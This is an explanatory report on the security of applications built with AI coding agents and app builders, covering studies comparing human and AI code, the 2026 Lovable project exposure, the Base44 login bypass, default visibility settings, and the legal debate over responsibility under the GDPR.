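Neither the audit of 200 applications nor SusVibes can show whether coding agents write less secure code than people do. Deng and colleagues' audit had no matched group of applications written by people. For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues included only tasks that a programmer had once got wrong, so the human failure rate was 100% by design.

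Three studies do compare human and AI code, and they disagree:

- Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined proposed changes to popular GitHub projects, using human changes from projects where agents also worked and from the same months. Suspicious patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its changes were also much larger.
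- Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, studied developers who had agreed to share their sessions with coding agents. When an agent wrote nearly all of the code, a scanner found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.12 when people wrote everything and 0.15 when they shared the work.
- Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, paired 787,562 human functions with AI versions written from the same short descriptions. The AI versions had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C they had fewer high-severity findings than the human code.

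Kraishan comes closest to a matched comparison, but the changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, and searching them for eight kinds of suspicious pattern can't reveal missing checks. In the SWE-chat data, developers chose which work to give the agents, so the agents may have had the riskier tasks. Improta and colleagues compared single functions, mostly from older models.

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, also find the earlier research contradictory and attribute the contradictions to inconsistent methods. They argue that people and models should get the same task under the same conditions. They object that a model working from a function's description arguably has a different task from the person who wrote the original function.

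None of these studies applied the same audit to whole applications that people and agents had built from the same specification, so the 91% figure can't show how much of the insecurity is due to AI. The figure comes from public GitHub projects with traces of only two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and private projects may differ. The main results were similar for both tools. Claude Code was also one of the auditors, so it may have missed the kinds of mistake it makes itself, although the second AI auditor and the human checks reduce that risk.

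A proper comparison would also require deciding which people to compare with. Professional developers may not always be the right choice, because a club secretary without an AI app builder might have kept the members' phone numbers in a spreadsheet instead of hiring a developer.

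## Platform flaws, default settings and the dispute over responsibility

App owners who knew what to look for could have found most of the mistakes described so far, but not flaws in the platforms themselves, because that code ran on the platform companies' servers. A single platform flaw could also affect thousands of projects.

### The Lovable exposure of April 2026

On 20 April 2026 a security researcher who posts on X as @weezerOSINT said that anyone with a free Lovable account could open other customers' projects. According to The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*, the researcher could read source code, database credentials, customer data and the chats in which people had told the AI what to build. People paste error messages into these chats, explain how their business works and share passwords. Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach* reports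 that one chat history included names, email addresses and dates of birth, and that the researcher's screenshots appeared to confirm this.

Lovable's servers checked that a request came from a signed-in user, but not that the user had permission to access the project. This is much the same mistake as a database policy that lets any signed-in user read every row, but this time the flaw was in Lovable's own systems.

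The exposure also affected people who had never used Lovable. One project belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish nonprofit. The Next Web reports that the project's exposed records included names, job titles, LinkedIn profiles and customer IDs from the payment company Stripe. The researcher had also found database credentials in projects' source code. According to *Lovable’s 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article for a software contractor, these included Supabase's secret key as well as the harmless public one. Wondrasek doesn't say how many projects contained the secret key.

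Lovable could have acted weeks earlier. The researcher had reported the flaw on 3 March through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other businesses, and a later report was marked as a duplicate. Wondrasek, citing Lovable's account of the incident, says the first report of the flaw came on 22 February.

The researcher believed that Lovable had fixed the flaw for new projects but not for old ones, based on a comparison of two projects by the same developer. Lovable's servers blocked access to one created in April 2026 but returned the full source code of an older one that the developer had edited ten days before. Lovable had also made new projects private by default in December 2025, which could also explain the difference. Unless both projects had the same visibility setting, the comparison can't show whether Lovable had fixed anything.

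Lovable's first statement that day began, "We did not suffer a data breach." The company said that its documentation had not made clear what "public" meant, that chats on public projects were no longer visible, and that showing the code of public projects was intentional. In a second statement, Lovable apologized and said it had originally modelled public projects on those of the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can read the code, but many customers thought "public" meant only that people could visit their finished site. According to that statement, the company later hid the chats on all public projects, then accidentally made them visible again in February 2026 while merging its permission systems. CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility* reprints both statements.

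The second statement also said HackerOne's staff had closed the reports because they thought chats were meant to be visible. In a later blog post, which Wondrasek quotes, Lovable acknowledged that the staff had used "outdated internal documentation" that Lovable had supplied. Wondrasek reports that the company released a fix within two hours of the public disclosure, 76 days after the February mistake, and made all the old public projects private.

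Lovable says that private projects were never affected. Wondrasek writes that researchers dispute this, but gives no example that would settle it. If Lovable is right, a careful customer could have avoided the exposure by making old projects private. But customers on the free plan could not make projects private until May 2025, and few people would think to recheck chats that the company had already closed.

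### The Base44 login bypass

Wiz found a flaw in Base44 on 9 July 2025, soon after the website company Wix bought the service. Businesses used Base44 for internal chatbots, knowledge bases and HR tools, and they could restrict an application to invited staff who signed in through the company's own login system. Base44's registration service did not check for that restriction. An outsider who knew an application's ID, which was not secret, could create a verified account and get in. Wiz confirmed the problem on several companies' applications.

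Wix fixed the Base44 flaw within a day and said it had found no sign that an attacker had used it. As Wiz points out, every application on a shared platform inherits the platform's weaknesses. Sharing a platform also makes repairs much easier. Base44's customers didn't have to do anything, whereas after the 2025 Lovable disclosure each application owner had to find and correct their own database rules.

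Like Lovable and Base44, the AI app builder Orchids had a security flaw, which the BBC saw demonstrated in February 2026.

### Public unless someone changes the setting

Even when a platform works as designed, its settings can mislead people. Wiz found that anyone could sign up for a Base44 application under the default setting and under one of the two settings labelled "private". Only the option with a company login restricted access to invited users.

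In May 2026 the Israeli security firm Red Access said it had found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and the hosting service Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports the firm's explanation that some tools made applications public unless the user switched them to private. Search engines had indexed many of the applications, so people could come across them by chance.

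These applications could leak data even if their databases were configured exactly as their owners asked, for example through a page that displayed patient records to every visitor.

Red Access, which sells security services, found the applications while doing research for its customers on employees' unauthorized use of AI. Axios itself checked several, which contained details of clinical trials in the UK, a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a cabinet supplier's unredacted customer service conversations. Red Access also described conversations with patients at a children's long-term care facility and a couple's plan for a vacation in Belgium, including their hotel and dinner reservations.

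Lovable and Base44 said Red Access had not given them the web addresses they needed to investigate, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said Red Access had given Replit only 24 hours before going to the press. He added that public applications are supposed to be accessible and that users can change the setting with one click. Base44's spokesperson said the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public, and compared a public application to any other public web page.

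That comparison works for an owner who chose public access, but it is much weaker for an employee who thought only colleagues could see a link. The 380,000 figure includes both, along with ordinary websites meant for the public, and Red Access's findings do not show how many owners deliberately chose public access.

### Supabase closes new tables

Supabase extended its new default permissions to existing projects on 30 October 2026. As Abbi Labs notes, new tables are no longer available through the Data API automatically, and requests for them fail until someone grants permission. If the builder forgets to do this, the page doesn't work, but the data isn't exposed.

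Suppose the club created its `profiles` table in March 2026 with row-level security off, and adds a `payments` table in December. The `payments` table starts closed, but `profiles` keeps its old permissions, so strangers can still read it. For the same reason, the change alone closed none of the 16,326 databases that UpGuard had found open in September.

The new default also doesn't correct bad rules. The club's site can't show a member's payments without access to the table, so the agent will probably add the missing permission. If it adds no row-level rule, or one that is always true, the payments become public. But opening a table now requires an explicit instruction in the code, which a reviewer or an automated check can find.

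### Checks before publication

Lovable has scanned applications automatically before publication since June 2026. The scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and looks for missing row-level policies, other database misconfigurations and gaps in authorization. Lovable says it can fix some problems without affecting how the application works, but Fla reports in *Lovable adds automatic security scanning before publishing* that owners have to opt in to automatic fixes. A deeper scan in Lovable's *Security view* reviews all of a project's code, but the owner has to start it.

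If the quick scan finds a critical problem in an application that uses Lovable's built-in backend, a dialog offers to have the AI fix it, but the owner can publish anyway. Administrators of a workspace (a shared account for a team) can turn on a setting that blocks publication while critical problems remain. Replit has a similar setting, described in its *Project Security Center*.

A blocking setting helps a company control what its employees publish. It does less for people working alone, because they are their own administrators and can only block themselves. Lovable's *What happens if I publish with critical findings?* advises against doing so and tells anyone who must to document the findings and have a "mitigation plan". This advice is sensible for a software team, but a club secretary is unlikely to know how to write a mitigation plan.

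It is also unclear how well the current scan checks whether a rule is correct, rather than just whether it exists. Palmer criticized the 2025 version on this point. The Crissy Field study that Cornelißen summarizes can't be used to settle this, because more than half of the period it covers came before the automatic scan.

### The argument over responsibility

Lovable disputed Palmer's CVE entry, arguing that customers are responsible for their applications' data. Lovable's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 15 September, takes the same position. The company argues that customers decide what to build, what data to collect and whether to publish. They also accept its terms and get a free scan whose warnings they can act on or ignore. On this view, customers who publish an unsafe application are responsible for the resulting leak.

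Customers control the purpose of an application. The secretary decided to collect phone numbers, and only the club can say whether members should see one another's numbers. But customers have much less control over the access rules, because the agent writes them. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, more than half of the flaws came from protections that the user had not asked for and the agent had left out. The comparison with an ordinary web page also fails here, because a conventional hosting company stores code that its customer wrote or hired someone to write, whereas an AI app builder supplies the code as well.

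Accepting the terms settles some questions between Lovable and its customer, but the club members whose phone numbers leak never agreed to those terms. Customers also need an accurate idea of a risk before they can knowingly accept it. Semafor reported that Lovable, in its 2025 thread on X about security, promised to help keep people's applications secure even if they had no expertise. A customer who believed that would have had little reason to commission a security review.

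Palmer traces the flaw to Lovable's failure to enforce secure default settings. People who can't read code can't judge whether it is safe, so the default settings have to protect them. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, gave this view some support. He told Semafor that developers can connect an application's users directly to a database correctly, but that the odds are "extremely low". Dor Zvi, Red Access's chief executive, doubts that everyone can be taught about security. He gave the example of a parent who builds things with Lovable and is unlikely to think about "role-based access".

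The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position in its general principles for technology products, which predate vibe coding. It says security should work without extensive configuration and not depend on the user's technical understanding.

Safe defaults have limits, though, because the club's announcements must be public but its profiles must not, and no single default is right for both. If every table starts closed, the agent that opens the announcements can also open the profiles by mistake. Palmer's argument therefore implies that the platform must do more than change its settings. It would have to find out who should see what, and test whether the finished application behaves that way. Owners can help if the platform asks them in ordinary language. Few of Lovable's customers could evaluate a warning about a permissive policy, but almost all could say whether strangers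 should be able to read their members' phone numbers.

Platforms are well placed to run such tests. Crissy Field could identify thousands of Lovable projects that sent email addresses to visitors, even from outside the platform. Lovable knows which projects it hosts and who owns them, so it could run similar checks and contact the owners.

In November 2026 Lovable raised the idea of suspending seriously unsafe applications. This would depart significantly from its position on the CVE, because a company that takes unsafe applications offline accepts some responsibility for judging them. Lovable would also need a more accurate test than an outside scan. Some of the projects Crissy Field identified showed only public contact addresses, and suspending a working business's application over these would do real harm.

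### What non-experts can reasonably build

Stricter controls would have a drawback, because people who can't program have good reasons to make software. In a customer story published by Anthropic, whose models Lovable uses, Lovable's co-founder Anton Osika describes wanting to serve people the story calls "domain experts who knew exactly what their work needed". The story is marketing, but its point is sound. A nurse or a shop owner may understand a problem better than any programmer they could hire, and many useful tools are too small to justify hiring one.

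The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI coding tools, encourages vibe coding for personal tools and prototypes, where a failure mostly affects the person who made them. For production software, Willison expects a programmer to review the code and understand it well enough to explain it. *How to Use Lovable Responsibly* (Patel, 2026) likewise recommends Lovable for experimenting with ideas and warns that code that works in a demonstration can fail in real use.

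The distinction is harder to apply on an AI app builder, where a prototype can become a public service without anyone rewriting it. The Belgian vacation plan was clearly a personal tool, but it was also on the open web. A prototype filled with invented names is safe to publish even if its access rules are wrong. Once the first real customer signs up, the same code can expose that person's data, and the owner may see no sign on the screen that the project has become production software.

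### Who is legally answerable

In the EU, responsibility depends mainly on who counts as the "controller" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meaning the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. For the members' site, the controller is the club. It must protect the data and inform members of any breach that puts them at high risk. It must also report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The club has these duties even though an AI wrote the code. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. That exemption may cover a couple's private travel planner but is unlikely to cover a club's membership database.

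The regulation also requires controllers to ensure that, by default, personal data does not become available to an unlimited number of people without the individual's intervention. This rule is clearly meant to prevent cases such as a table of phone numbers that any stranger can read. European law therefore already requires safe defaults, but it places the duty on the club and only encourages the makers of products and services to design them with data protection in mind.

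A company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf is a "processor". Processors must keep the data secure and tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and they may have to pay compensation if they fail in their own obligations. Lovable describes itself as a processor for some of the data its customers' applications collect. Writing the database rules would not necessarily make Lovable a controller, because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepts that a processor may choose detailed security measures. So when an application leaks data because of a missing row-level rule, the regulator would normally question whoever built the application first, though the platform might also be held responsible for its part.

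The April 2026 exposure is different because the failure was in Lovable's own access controls. Under Lovable's current policy, the company is the controller for customers' prompts and code, and its lead regulator is the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure and unauthorized access, even if nothing was stolen. Lovable could argue that all access to projects marked "public" was authorized because they were open to everyone. That argument would be difficult to make for the chats, which the company had deliberately closed to the public and then reopened by mistake.

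The Next Web notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not specifically address the security of code that AI models generate for end users.
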